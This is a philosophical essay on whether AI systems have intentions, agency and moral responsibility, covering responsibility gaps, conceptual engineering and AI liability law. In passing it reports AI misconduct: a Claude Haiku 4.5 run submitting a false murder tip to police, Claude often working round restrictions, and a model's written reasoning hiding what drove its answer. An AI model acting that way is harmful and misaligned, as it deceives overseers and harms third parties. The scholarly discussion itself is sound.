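People in 1750 knew how to use the word "water", but they didn't know that water is H₂O. In the 1970s Putnam imagined a distant planet where the liquid that fills the rivers and quenches thirst has a different chemical structure, XYZ, and he said that this liquid isn't water. An English visitor in 1750 would have called it water and been wrong, and he could not have discovered his mistake by reflecting on the word. Chemists discovered what water is, and the American philosopher Saul Kripke argued that such discoveries can be necessary truths: if water is H₂O, then nothing without that structure could have been water.

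Perhaps intending is similar. Neuroscientists might discover that the same brain process occurs whenever people intend something and produces their intentions, and conclude that "intention" has referred to that process all along. A machine that planned exactly as we do, but through a different process, would then only appear to have intentions, just as fool's gold only appears to be gold.

Jackson replies that nobody has been to the planet, so we know that XYZ isn't water by judging an imaginary case, which is how conceptual analysis works. Our judgment shows that we use "water" for whatever has the same nature as the watery stuff around us. According to *A Defense of Conceptual Analysis* (2007), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, Jackson thinks we can then know without doing any chemistry that *if* H₂O is the watery stuff we are acquainted with, then "water covers most of the Earth"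 is true just when H₂O covers most of the Earth. Chemists have to find out whether H₂O is that stuff. Chalmers and Jackson add that we can judge equally well that if our own lakes turn out to contain XYZ, then water is XYZ.

It matters whether we use "intention" as we use "water", for something with a hidden nature, or as we use "brake", for whatever does a certain job. Verdicts about cases can help us decide. If scientists found that half the population carry out their plans using a different brain process from the other half, we would hardly say that only one half have intentions, which suggests that "intention" is more like "brake".

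### The role and what plays it

Jackson made this division of labour central to his book *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). He starts from philosophers who try to describe the whole world in a limited vocabulary, such as that of physics. They must either find a place in their description for everything else they believe in, including minds and free choices, or deny that it exists. An AI researcher who describes a model in terms of parameters, internal activity, text and requests to use tools is in a similar position when someone asks where the intention is.

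She can't answer without some idea of what she is looking for. Jackson compares her kind of problem to that of bounty hunters, who are after a person and not a poster, but who won't get far if they ignore the description on the poster. He would get the description from ordinary people's verdicts about cases. He would treat these as data, discount the ones that come from confusion, and look for the theory that best explains the rest. As Yablo, in *Red, Bitter, Best*, explains, Jackson then defines the thing as whatever plays the part that the theory describes. If T is the everyday theory of intention, we can write

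intention = the state x for which T(x) is true

Here T(x) is the theory with the word "intention" replaced by x. Someone who had never heard the word could use T(x) to look for intentions in a brain or a computer. In *Physicalism and the A Priori*, Jackson gives the simpler example of a fuel gauge. The gauge carries information about the tank because its pointer moves with the amount of fuel. The exact account is controversial, but Jackson thinks we can give it without using the concept of information.

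Suppose somebody has asked an AI agent to pay a company's suppliers, and we want to know whether it intends to pay the one in Lisbon by Friday:

1. *Collect verdicts about cases.* The man running a deep bath doesn't intend to use up the hot water. Davidson's man intends to build a squirrel house even if he never starts. This takes no evidence about the AI agent, though a survey can check that other people agree.
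2. *State the role.* The verdicts might lead us to Bratman's account of an intention as a commitment that shapes later planning.
3. *Find a candidate.* It might be a line in the agent's saved to-do list, or a pattern of activity inside the model. Someone has to examine the system to find it.
4. *Test whether the candidate plays the role.* Delete the line and see whether the agent still works towards the payment. Block the usual payment method. Offer the agent another task that would make it miss Friday. Only experiments can tell us what happens.
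5. *Draw the conclusion.* If the candidate plays the role, the agent intends to pay the supplier. The "if" comes from the analysis, so this step needs no further evidence.

Lindsey and colleagues completed part of the fourth step when they altered the rhyme that Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned and saw the line change.

A real candidate will probably play the role only in part; the to-do list, for example, might guide the agent for an hour and then lose its influence. Jackson lets us adjust a concept when what we find is near enough to what people had in mind, but he says we have changed the subject if we give up too much of what they believe about intention. He also warns against immodest analysis, which tries to establish what the world is like. Analysis can modestly claim that if chatbots lie, they have beliefs, but it would be immodest to conclude that they have beliefs because everyone says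 they lie.

The everyday theory of intention may be wrong, just as the description on a poster may be. Jackson's remark about changing the subject does not fully answer this. As *A Defense of Conceptual Analysis* points out, the remark supports the weaker claim that everyday beliefs limit what an intention could be, not the claim that they define it. Laurence and Margolis, in *Concepts and Conceptual Analysis*, also reject Jackson's claim that opponents of analysis rely on it without admitting it, though they think judgements about cases may still have a significant role.

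The method works less well for responsibility than for intention. To be responsible is partly to be a *fitting* target of blame, and we can't find fittingness by inspecting a model's parameters. Defining "fitting" by its role too doesn't avoid the problem, because any theory of fitting blame will use words like "fair" and "reasonable". Yablo makes a similar objection to Jackson's account of right and wrong, on which rightness is whatever fills the role of rightness in the morality people would reach after enough critical debate. That debate could go badly, so it has to be *reasonable*, and defining "reasonable" by where reasonable debate would lead is circular.

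Yablo also doubts that people would let any such definition settle the question. Suppose a woman agrees that an AI agent responds to moral reasons and that its way of deciding is its own, as Fischer and Ravizza require, but still thinks it isn't to blame. She may be wrong, but we wouldn't accuse her of misunderstanding the word "blame".

### Cases nobody thought of

Jackson's method starts from verdicts about cases, but for some cases there may be no verdict. In 1945 the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined checking that there is a cat next door by seeing it, stroking it and hearing it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. He asked whether we should say that it was an extraordinary cat or that it belonged to a new species. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that a word has *open texture* if there could be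 something for which neither our use of the word nor the facts settle whether the word applies.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but we can make it more exact by agreeing on a height. We can't close every gap in "cat" because we don't know in advance where the gaps are. He thought even "gold" has such gaps, since a metal might pass all the chemical tests for gold but give off a new kind of radiation.

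Simon Blackburn gives a more realistic example, the word "mother". People could once assume that the woman who produced the egg was the woman who carried the child. Now that doctors can transfer embryos, these can be two different women, and a third may raise the child. Blackburn thinks it is fruitless to ask which of them is the *real* mother.

Asking who sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police may be fruitless in the same way. When a person sends a false tip, that one person decides to send it, has the character that explains it, and can be reproached for it the following week. Here, a single run of Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in the form and then ended. The tendencies behind the tip belong to parameters that many other runs share, and the police reproached the company.

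Shapiro and Roberts say that speakers can easily deal with such cases once they arise, by deciding whether the old word applies, letting it have two senses, or coining new terms such as "gestational mother". Programmers similarly use different words for a model and a run.

But open texture is easy to overuse. Ben-Yami (2025) objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions of meaning from questions about what we can know. A biologist who examined the cat, for example, might find out what it was. Similarly, we can't tell whether a model feels anything, but that doesn't show that the meaning of "feels" leaves the matter open. Putnam's conclusion that we must decide whether Oscar is conscious follows only if there is nothing left to find out. Many new cases also clearly fit our existing concepts. Nobody had to extend the rules of English before saying that Deep Blue had won. Chalmers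 and Jackson accept a limited version of Waismann's point, that some concepts may lose definite application in situations very unlike those we take for granted.

### What is left when we drop the word?

In 1907 William James described a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. James said that whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what we mean by "go round". The man is north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, so in one sense he does, but he is never behind it, so in another sense he doesn't. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so the only thing left to argue about is what "go round" means.

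Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, says that a dispute is verbal if it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what a word means. His test is to ban the word and its synonyms, then see whether the two sides can find a sentence that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. If they can, the dispute was not merely verbal, and if they can't, it probably was. He allows an exception for words that express ideas so basic that we have no other way to state the disagreement. If "good" were our only moral word, people would still disagree about morality after it was banned, but they would be unable to state their disagreements.

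List would accept that many present AI systems are agents, but Barandiaran and Almendros would not. Chalmers suggests giving each side's definition its own label. An agent₁ could be anything that meets List's conditions, and an agent₂ anything whose goals arise from keeping itself alive. The two sides might agree that a program that books flights and answers email is an agent₁ but not an agent₂. If they also agreed about what the program will do and how we should treat it, their disagreement would only have been about the word "agent".

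Usually people disagree about more than that. Even if we ban "agent", "agency", "act" and "autonomous", they may still disagree about:

- whether a system that can't get a result in one way will look for another, including ways its users have forbidden
- whether one internal state guides it through many kinds of task, or many separate habits together look like a goal
- whether it will pursue results that nobody asked for when it has no reason to think anyone is watching
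- whether anything can go well or badly for the system itself
- whether it makes sense to resent it, or only the company that runs it.

Researchers can investigate much of this by experiment. It is harder to find out whether anything can go well or badly for the system, partly because people disagree about whether that requires feeling. Whether resentment makes sense is partly a moral question, and the exception may apply here. If we also ban "blame", "deserve" and "fair", we may no longer be able to say what we disagree about.

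Some arguments about definitions are more than verbal. Véliz denies that algorithms can be moral agents, and Semler thinks that some could be. Even if we banned the term "moral agent", they would still disagree about whether something that had never felt anything could understand why it is wrong to hurt people. A purely verbal dispute can also matter a great deal if, for example, a contract or a law uses the disputed word.

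Chalmers, in *Conceptual Analysis and Ordinary Language Philosophy*, concludes that we should decide what we want belief or free will to do or explain, and then find out what can play that role. He thinks we learn little from asking what belief or free will really is. Suppose List persuaded everyone that "free will" correctly describes what some complex AI systems have. Johnson could accept this, say that moral responsibility requires something more, and hardly change her view of computers.

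We might want a belief to be a single state that tracks the facts, guides what its owner does and comes out in what its owner says. In people, one state often plays all three roles. In the experiments where a hint changed a model's answer but did not appear in its written reasoning, what influenced the answer differed from what the reasoning reported. Chalmers would say that it matters little which of the two we call a belief. That seems right, but we still need some analysis to choose which roles to ask about, because we choose them by working out what we wanted to know when we asked whether the model believed something.

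### Is agency one kind of thing?

If one pure gold ring melts at 1,064°C, we can expect the next one to do the same, because both consist of atoms with 79 protons and this explains how they behave. Philosophers call categories that support such predictions *natural kinds*. The name "jade", by contrast, covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so we may learn nothing about one by testing the other. Many biological categories fall in between. Members of a species tend to share a large cluster of features, though some members lack one or more of them. The American philosopher Richard Boyd argued that such clusters can be natural kinds if something, such as common descent, keeps the features together.

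If agency were like gold, much of what we know about human agents would carry over to machines. People who pursue goals usually mind if they fail, resist interference and want to go on living. If these traits followed from the nature of agency, we could expect them of any machine with goals.

Some arguments about AI assume that agents share a nature that becomes clearer as they become more capable. On one common view, capable agents will end up behaving as if they were maximising a single quantity, called utility, because anyone who doesn't can be exploited. Suppose Ana prefers teaching for £31,000 to teaching for £30,000, but has no preference between either teaching job and working as a baker. She swaps the better-paid teaching job for the bakery, and then the bakery for the worse-paid teaching job, because she has no objection to either swap. She ends up with a job she likes less than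 the one she started with. But she can avoid this without ranking baking against teaching, by swapping only for a job she prefers to the one she has. We could still describe her as maximising something, but we could describe almost any behaviour that way.

Some critics conclude that agency is not a natural kind. They compare it with personal identity as the British philosopher Derek Parfit understood it. Parfit thought that being the same person as a certain child consists only in how your body, memories and character are connected with the child's. Similarly, "agent" may be a convenient summary of facts about how a system forms goals, makes plans and controls what it does. The summary works for human beings because these things go together in us, but it may mislead us about machines.

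This is a good reason not to assume that every agent will turn out like us, but the word may still be useful for prediction. Evolution and reinforcement learning are very different processes, but both preserve behaviour that succeeds, which is why both produce things that try another route when the first is blocked. How we should classify such things also depends on what we want to know. Shapiro and Roberts note that cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. A security engineer who wants to know whether a system will get round a barrier might sensibly group it with foxes, but a judge deciding whom to punish would not.

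The word "agent" also has largely unrelated senses, as in "bleaching agent" and "estate agent". Nobody confuses those two, but people can easily switch senses when they argue that agents have interests, that a certain program is an AI agent, and that it therefore has interests.

The kind of agency at issue here looks most like a cluster of features, so profiles like Dung's describe it better than a single verdict. To infer one feature from another, we have to know why they occur together. In animals, natural selection favoured pursuing food, avoiding injury and feeling pain in bodies that could starve or bleed to death. Reinforcement learning can produce the pursuit of goals without any such body. When a person works round every obstacle, we can usually infer that she cares about the result and will be disappointed if she fails. Anthropic found that Claude often works round restrictions,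 but we can't make the same inference about Claude until we know whether the cause of its persistence also gives it anything like care or disappointment.

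## If machines fail the conditions, should we change the concepts?

Present AI agents probably fail the conditions for blame. This often isn't a problem, because when a tool injures someone we can blame a person who made it or used it badly. But some philosophers think machines that learn will cause harms for which no person meets the conditions either, even though it seems someone should answer for them. They call this a *responsibility gap*. We could put up with such gaps, or refuse to build machines that cause them. We could also change what we mean by "responsible" or "moral agent" so that the gaps close.

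### Who answers for a machine that learns?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control. A machine's manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by specifying how the machine will behave. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If you use a candle in the normal way and burn your house down, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

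This arrangement breaks down when a machine keeps learning after its maker has sold it. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and avoids anything that looks like the difficult stretches. One day it drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle was relying on experience it had gathered on Mars. In another example, a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so it is bound to make some errors, but its manufacturer could not have predicted this one. Matthias concludes that blaming anyone for such errors would be unjust, and he doesn't expect us to give the machines up.

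He admits that the manufacturer might be at fault for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but calls this "a different point". It seems to be much the same point, because a manufacturer who knows that a lift will make errors can limit how long it leaves anyone waiting, and we can blame her if she doesn't.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes a case with more at stake. An autonomous aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not mistaken them for anyone else. It may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

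- *The programmers* may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. In any case, a system that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor controlled. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home.
- *The commanding officer* accepted a risk, as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target. But the more the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices.
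- *The aircraft* could be responsible only if we could punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment has to make its target suffer in a way that could move us to pity. Friction in its gears would not count.

Sparrow holds that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, because otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. He therefore thinks it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons whose killings no one can be responsible for. He argues that building a robot that could suffer would not help, because we would then have to mourn it as we mourn a soldier, and robots were meant to spare us such losses. He also does not expect the armed forces to keep requiring human approval for every attack, because battles are becoming too fast for it.

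### Is there really a gap?

Someone who knows he has epilepsy drives to work, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car when it hit her. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues that he is still responsible, because he decided to drive and knew what might happen. By the same reasoning, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon is responsible for the civilians it kills. She can't predict which accident will happen, but she knows, or should know, what kinds of accident to expect.

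The chapter and Sparrow draw opposite conclusions from the example of child soldiers. Sparrow says that nobody controls a child army, so civilians can die without anyone being responsible for their deaths. The chapter says that the officer who gave the child a gun is responsible. Most people would probably agree with the chapter, but Sparrow could reply that the officer is to blame for arming a child, whatever the child then does. If two officers each arm a child and only one child kills someone, both officers have taken the same risk and made the same decision. Whether the officer who armed the killer is also to blame for the death is an old problem about luck, and it arises for drunk drivers as much as for commanders of robots.

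The chapter accepts that there may be a gap when nobody could have foreseen the harm. A gap also requires that the people involved were careful. The false tip to the Philadelphia police does not look like such a case. Anthropic let the model use live web pages without ruling out submitting forms, so the company could have foreseen that the model would submit one where it shouldn't. A gap is also different from the problem of many hands, where several people are at fault and it is hard to work out who did what. The chapter's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987 and killed nearly 200 people. Someone had left its doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had made mistakes too.

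According to the chapter, even if there were gaps, they might not matter much. We blame people partly to prevent a repetition, and engineers can often do that by repairing the system. We also blame people to affirm that the victim mattered, which a funeral can do too. The point about repairs is good, although somebody must have the duty to make them. The point about funerals is weaker, because Sparrow says that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for the death and why they acted as they did, and a funeral doesn't tell them. How bad a gap would be therefore depends on what we want from blame.

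### What is responsibility for?

Suppose a philosopher says that a state's cyberattack on another country's power stations is an act of war. Koch, Löhr and Pinder use a similar claim in *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering* to distinguish three things she might be doing. She might be reporting what our concept of war already covers, describing what war really is, or proposing that we adopt a concept of war that covers such attacks, whether or not our present one does. The third is *conceptual engineering*, which means assessing concepts by how well they serve us and changing those that serve us badly.

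Himmelreich and Köhler (2022), in *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering*, think we should approach the responsibility gap by asking which concept of responsibility we should have. Matthias and Sparrow find a gap because they assume that responsibility requires a demanding kind of control, while other philosophers find none because they assume that less is enough. Conceptual analysis might show which assumption fits our current concept, but Himmelreich and Köhler see no reason to keep a concept just because we have it, particularly if another would serve the same purposes without leaving gaps.

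They therefore list six uses of the concept of responsibility and ask how well a less demanding version would serve each. Their example comes from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who holds that people are responsible for what a machine does if they start it, supervise it and can stop it, much as parents are responsible for a small child they can't fully control.

| Function | What we use responsibility for | Himmelreich and Köhler on whether supervision is enough |
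|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Judging people by their conduct | Yes, since we already judge people by habits and omissions they don't strictly control |
| Answerability | Deciding who must explain what happened and prevent a repetition | Yes, since supervising something already involves answering for it |
| Communication | Teaching people what morality expects | Yes, since a supervisor can pass the lesson on to the machine |
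| Desert | Deciding whom it is fair to punish or reward | Plausibly, at least in some cases |
| Incentive | Giving people a reason to behave well | Yes, since the supervisor is in the best position to change the machine |
| Compensation | Deciding who pays for damage | Yes, since a neighbour may have to pay when a storm blows his tree onto your car |

The argument is weakest on desert. Himmelreich and Köhler give two examples of people who deserve punishment without having strong control over the outcome. In the first, taken from Nyholm, an adult starts a bank robbery and lets a child do most of it, and the child gravely injures a bystander. In the second, someone presses the button of a machine whose only function is to kill somebody with a small probability, and a person dies. But the adult set out to commit a crime and the person who pressed the button risked a life for nothing, while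 someone who asks an AI agent to book a flight has done neither.

Himmelreich and Köhler reply that we might revise the concept of desert as well, after asking what that concept is for. But if we may revise desert whenever it conflicts with a proposed version of responsibility, no version could fail their test. A woman who faces prison because of something her AI agent did, which she could not have foreseen, can complain that this is unfair, and telling her that we have changed what "fair" means would not answer her complaint.

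The supervisor is also harder to identify than in 2022. Himmelreich and Köhler say only the user trains the system. Someone who runs an AI agent today can change its instructions and switch it off, but normally only the company can retrain the model. Once we separate the six functions, we no longer need to find one party who fits them all. The user may be the right person to explain why she gave the agent a task, the company the right party to stop it from happening again, and an insurer the right party to pay.

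Guido Löhr, who co-wrote the survey with the cyberattack example, has two doubts about using conceptual engineering for questions about AI. The first is that whether it is good or bad to stretch a word to cover machines depends on what follows from applying the word. If a robot is your friend, do you owe it loyalty, and may you sell it when a better model comes out? If it is your colleague, should the firm consider it for promotion? Philosophers often propose new conditions for using a word but forget to say what should follow when something meets them. Himmelreich and Köhler mostly avoid this problem because their six functions concern what we do with the word "responsible". But anyone who wants to count supervisors as responsible still has to say whether we may punish them or only demand an explanation.

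Löhr's second doubt is whether the method is new. People who argue about whether a robot can be a person have always appealed to what would follow if we called it one. He still thinks this is worth recognising, because they can then make these appeals openly and consult the people whom a change in the concept would affect.

### Moral agents that nobody blames

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders made one of the earliest detailed proposals in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They argue that we can say whether something is an agent only after choosing a *level of abstraction*, meaning a set of features to observe. For example, in the 1960s Donald Michie built a device out of matchboxes and beads that got better at noughts and crosses as it played. It seems to adapt if we watch only its moves, but not if we also know the fixed rule by which someone adds and removes beads after each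 game. Abel and colleagues later made a similar argument about reference frames.

Floridi and Sanders count something as an agent, at a chosen level of abstraction, if it responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside trigger, and can change the rules by which its state changes. It is a moral agent if it can also cause moral good or evil, even if it has no feelings, free will or mind. Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably qualify if we looked only at its behaviour during a run, though an engineer who knew that its parameters stayed fixed might say that it didn't adapt.

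Floridi and Sanders avoid an absurd conclusion by separating moral agency from responsibility. Their example is a search-and-rescue dog that saves a missing person's life but thinks it is playing a game. In their view, the dog is a moral agent but isn't morally responsible. We can likewise identify an AI system as the source of some evil, and modify, disconnect or delete it, without blaming it.

This does direct attention to the part of a system that needs changing. But we already trace an accident to faulty brakes and replace them, and it isn't obvious what we gain by calling the source a moral agent. The terminology can also mislead, because Floridi and Sanders call such agents "accountable", a word Shoemaker uses for the kind of responsibility that makes anger fitting.

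### Borrowing from company law

Companies can leave responsibility gaps too. A company may cause harm even though none of its employees, managers or directors could be held liable in court. As List explains in the interview by Franklin and Rachman, the law often closes the gap by holding the company itself liable and making it pay compensation. Some countries also convict companies of crimes.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List argues that an AI system could be a responsible moral agent if it met the right conditions. He suggests that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are built to function as moral agents or an arrangement transfers liability to someone else. He departs from our habit of reserving responsibility for human beings, but he doesn't lower the standard for being a responsible agent.

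The comparison with companies works better for compensation than for blame. A court can take a company's assets, but List himself asks how we would sanction an AI system. We could require each system to have a fund, but its maker or user would have to put the money in, so the fund would be a kind of insurance. A company also contains people who can feel ashamed of what it did and change how it works. For most present systems, the arrangement would only transfer liability, and that requires no new concept of a moral agent.

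### Agency as a status we give

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe propose dropping the question of what a moral agent is. They say the debate is stuck between philosophers who require consciousness or something like it and philosophers who require only the right functions. They would ask instead how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume the participants are morally responsible. For instance, should a hospital let an AI system make a final decision about treatment, or a firm let an AI agent make promises on its behalf?

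These questions are easier to act on, but the old ones remain. We let people make promises to us because they can understand what they have promised, remember it and feel bound by it. Before letting an AI agent make promises to us, we would want to know which of these things it can do. With Behdadi and Munthe's approach, we at least know which abilities to ask about in each case, and we don't have to settle whether the agent is a moral agent in general.

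Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel argue that a robot's moral standing arises from the relations people have with it, and isn't something we first discover by examining its properties. They have written mostly about how we should treat robots, but Coeckelbergh has also applied the idea to responsibility. He points out that responsibility involves the people affected by an action as well as the one who acts, and that they may demand reasons.

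Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, take a similar view of agency, based on sociology and linguistic anthropology. In some languages, including Samoan, speakers mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell", so their grammar can show whom they regard as an agent. Timaite and Castelle conclude that agency is a status people give one another as part of holding one another to account. They think it makes no sense to say that a model has more agency than the last one, as if agency were a quantity inside it. They suggest finding out whether people really treat an AI system as an agent by asking its users whether they would blame it, whether they would regard it as answerable, and whether they would give it a present and expect one in return.

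This is plausible if "agent" means someone whom people hold to account, but less plausible as a denial of minimal agency. Whether an AI agent looks for another route when someone blocks the first doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. People, too, can act without having to answer for it. A burglar whom nobody suspects has still committed the burglary. Timaite and Castelle could say that he belongs to a society that *would* hold him to account, but then his agency would depend on his membership, and they would have to explain what makes someone a suitable member.

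### Changing the subject and shifting the blame

Strawson's complaint that explication changes the subject also applies to some of these proposals. Someone who asks whether a machine can be a moral agent usually wants to know whether it could deserve blame. Floridi and Sanders answer yes to a question that leaves blame out. Himmelreich and Köhler can say that "responsible" was never precise, so making it precise in one way rather than another doesn't abandon the topic. Behdadi and Munthe change the subject openly and give their reasons. That is harmless as long as nobody assumes that what followed from the old concept also follows from the new one. It would be a mistake to show that a model is a moral agent because it can cause harm, and then conclude that it deserves blame for that harm.

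Véliz's worry that makers will escape blame applies to the new concepts too. Timaite and Castelle describe "agency washing", in which companies avoid liability for what their AI agents do. List's comparison is open to this abuse because company law already limits what shareholders can lose. If each AI agent could be its own company, a developer could give each one almost no money. List's requirement that someone take over the liability would prevent this, but a government that treated AI agents like companies without that requirement would make the problem worse.

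Timaite and Castelle's view has a similar weakness. If agency depends on how people regard a machine, a company can help to create it through advertising. Timaite and Castelle want regulators to license AI agents, as California has done with self-driving cars, and to settle who is accountable for them. That seems sensible, but the regulators would need to know what the machines can do. Himmelreich and Köhler's proposal has the opposite fault, because it could put blame on users who had little power to prevent the harm.

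### Can anyone redesign a word?

Nobody controls the meaning of "responsible" the way engineers control the design of a bridge. Van de Poel (2025), in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts and why it matters*, argues that this makes generic concepts, such as freedom, control or responsibility, much harder to redesign than specific ones. A generic concept is used for many purposes in many settings, while a specific concept has a definite use in one setting.

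Brain death is an example of a specific concept that succeeded. From the 1950s, mechanical ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating when the brain had no activity. Doctors needed to know how to treat such patients and whether they could take organs for transplant. A Harvard committee introduced "brain death" for these purposes in 1968. According to van de Poel, it succeeded because the committee did not try to define life and death in general.

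He gives four reasons why nobody could redesign the concept of responsibility in the same way. It serves no single purpose against which a new version could be judged. It is so closely tied to concepts such as freedom and agency that changing it would change them too. Its meaning is partly unspoken, so no group of experts controls it. And it is unclear who would have the right to change it, since people disagree about such concepts for political reasons that philosophers shouldn't try to define away.

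Concepts like responsibility do change, but van de Poel thinks people change them through social and political efforts, not by design. His argument counts against replacing "responsible" everywhere, but not against adding narrower terms. Hopster (2023), in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, distinguishes cases where technology leaves us without a suitable concept from cases where our concepts overlap. An AI agent that seems partly a tool and partly an employee is an example of overlap. A firm could name an "answerable supervisor" for each AI agent, with a duty to watch its work, explain what went wrong and stop it, instead of extending either word to cover the agent. The firm could do this without deciding whether the agent itself is responsible.

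### What lawmakers have chosen

Legislators have the authority to define words, at least for legal purposes. The law already defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on another's behalf. An abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), argues that AI agents are not agents in this sense because they are not legal persons and so can't consent to anything, own property or bear liability.

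Being a legal person has never required a mind. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 and appointed two people to speak for it. A legislature could do the same for an AI system without settling whether it thinks or feels. Also in 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", but the EU never created that status. Franklin and Rachman mention that in 2026 the government of Argentina was considering legal status for companies run by AI. But Utah forbids its public bodies to recognise an AI system, or a body of water, as a legal person.

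Other rules deal directly with Matthias's gap. Since 1 January 2026, people sued in California civil courts over harm involving an AI system they developed, modified or used have been unable to use the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it, so they may still avoid liability for the surprises that the handbook chapter also treats as possible gaps.

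The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to write into national law, treats software and AI systems as products. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if the product's behaviour causes harm.

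Matthias imagined a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child. Under the directive, the child could receive compensation even if nobody could be blamed. His stranded executive could not, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. A manufacturer may also escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can remove this defence. Victims of hacking may go uncompensated too. According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, when an intruder takes over an AI system, its developer is ordinarily liable only if its own conduct, such as poor security, contributed to the risk. McCullagh suggests considering liability without fault or compulsory insurance.

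These rules mostly perform one of Himmelreich and Köhler's six functions, deciding who pays. They also give makers an incentive to be careful, but they don't establish whether anyone deserves blame. Criminal law is harder to adapt because guilt often depends on what somebody knew, as it generally does in offences of false reporting. No person at Anthropic seems to have known about the Philadelphia tip until more than two months after Claude Haiku 4.5 sent it, and the model isn't a legal person. A legislature could solve this by attributing the model's knowledge to the company, much as courts already do with the knowledge of some employees. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the model knew something, and changing the definition of a company would not settle that.
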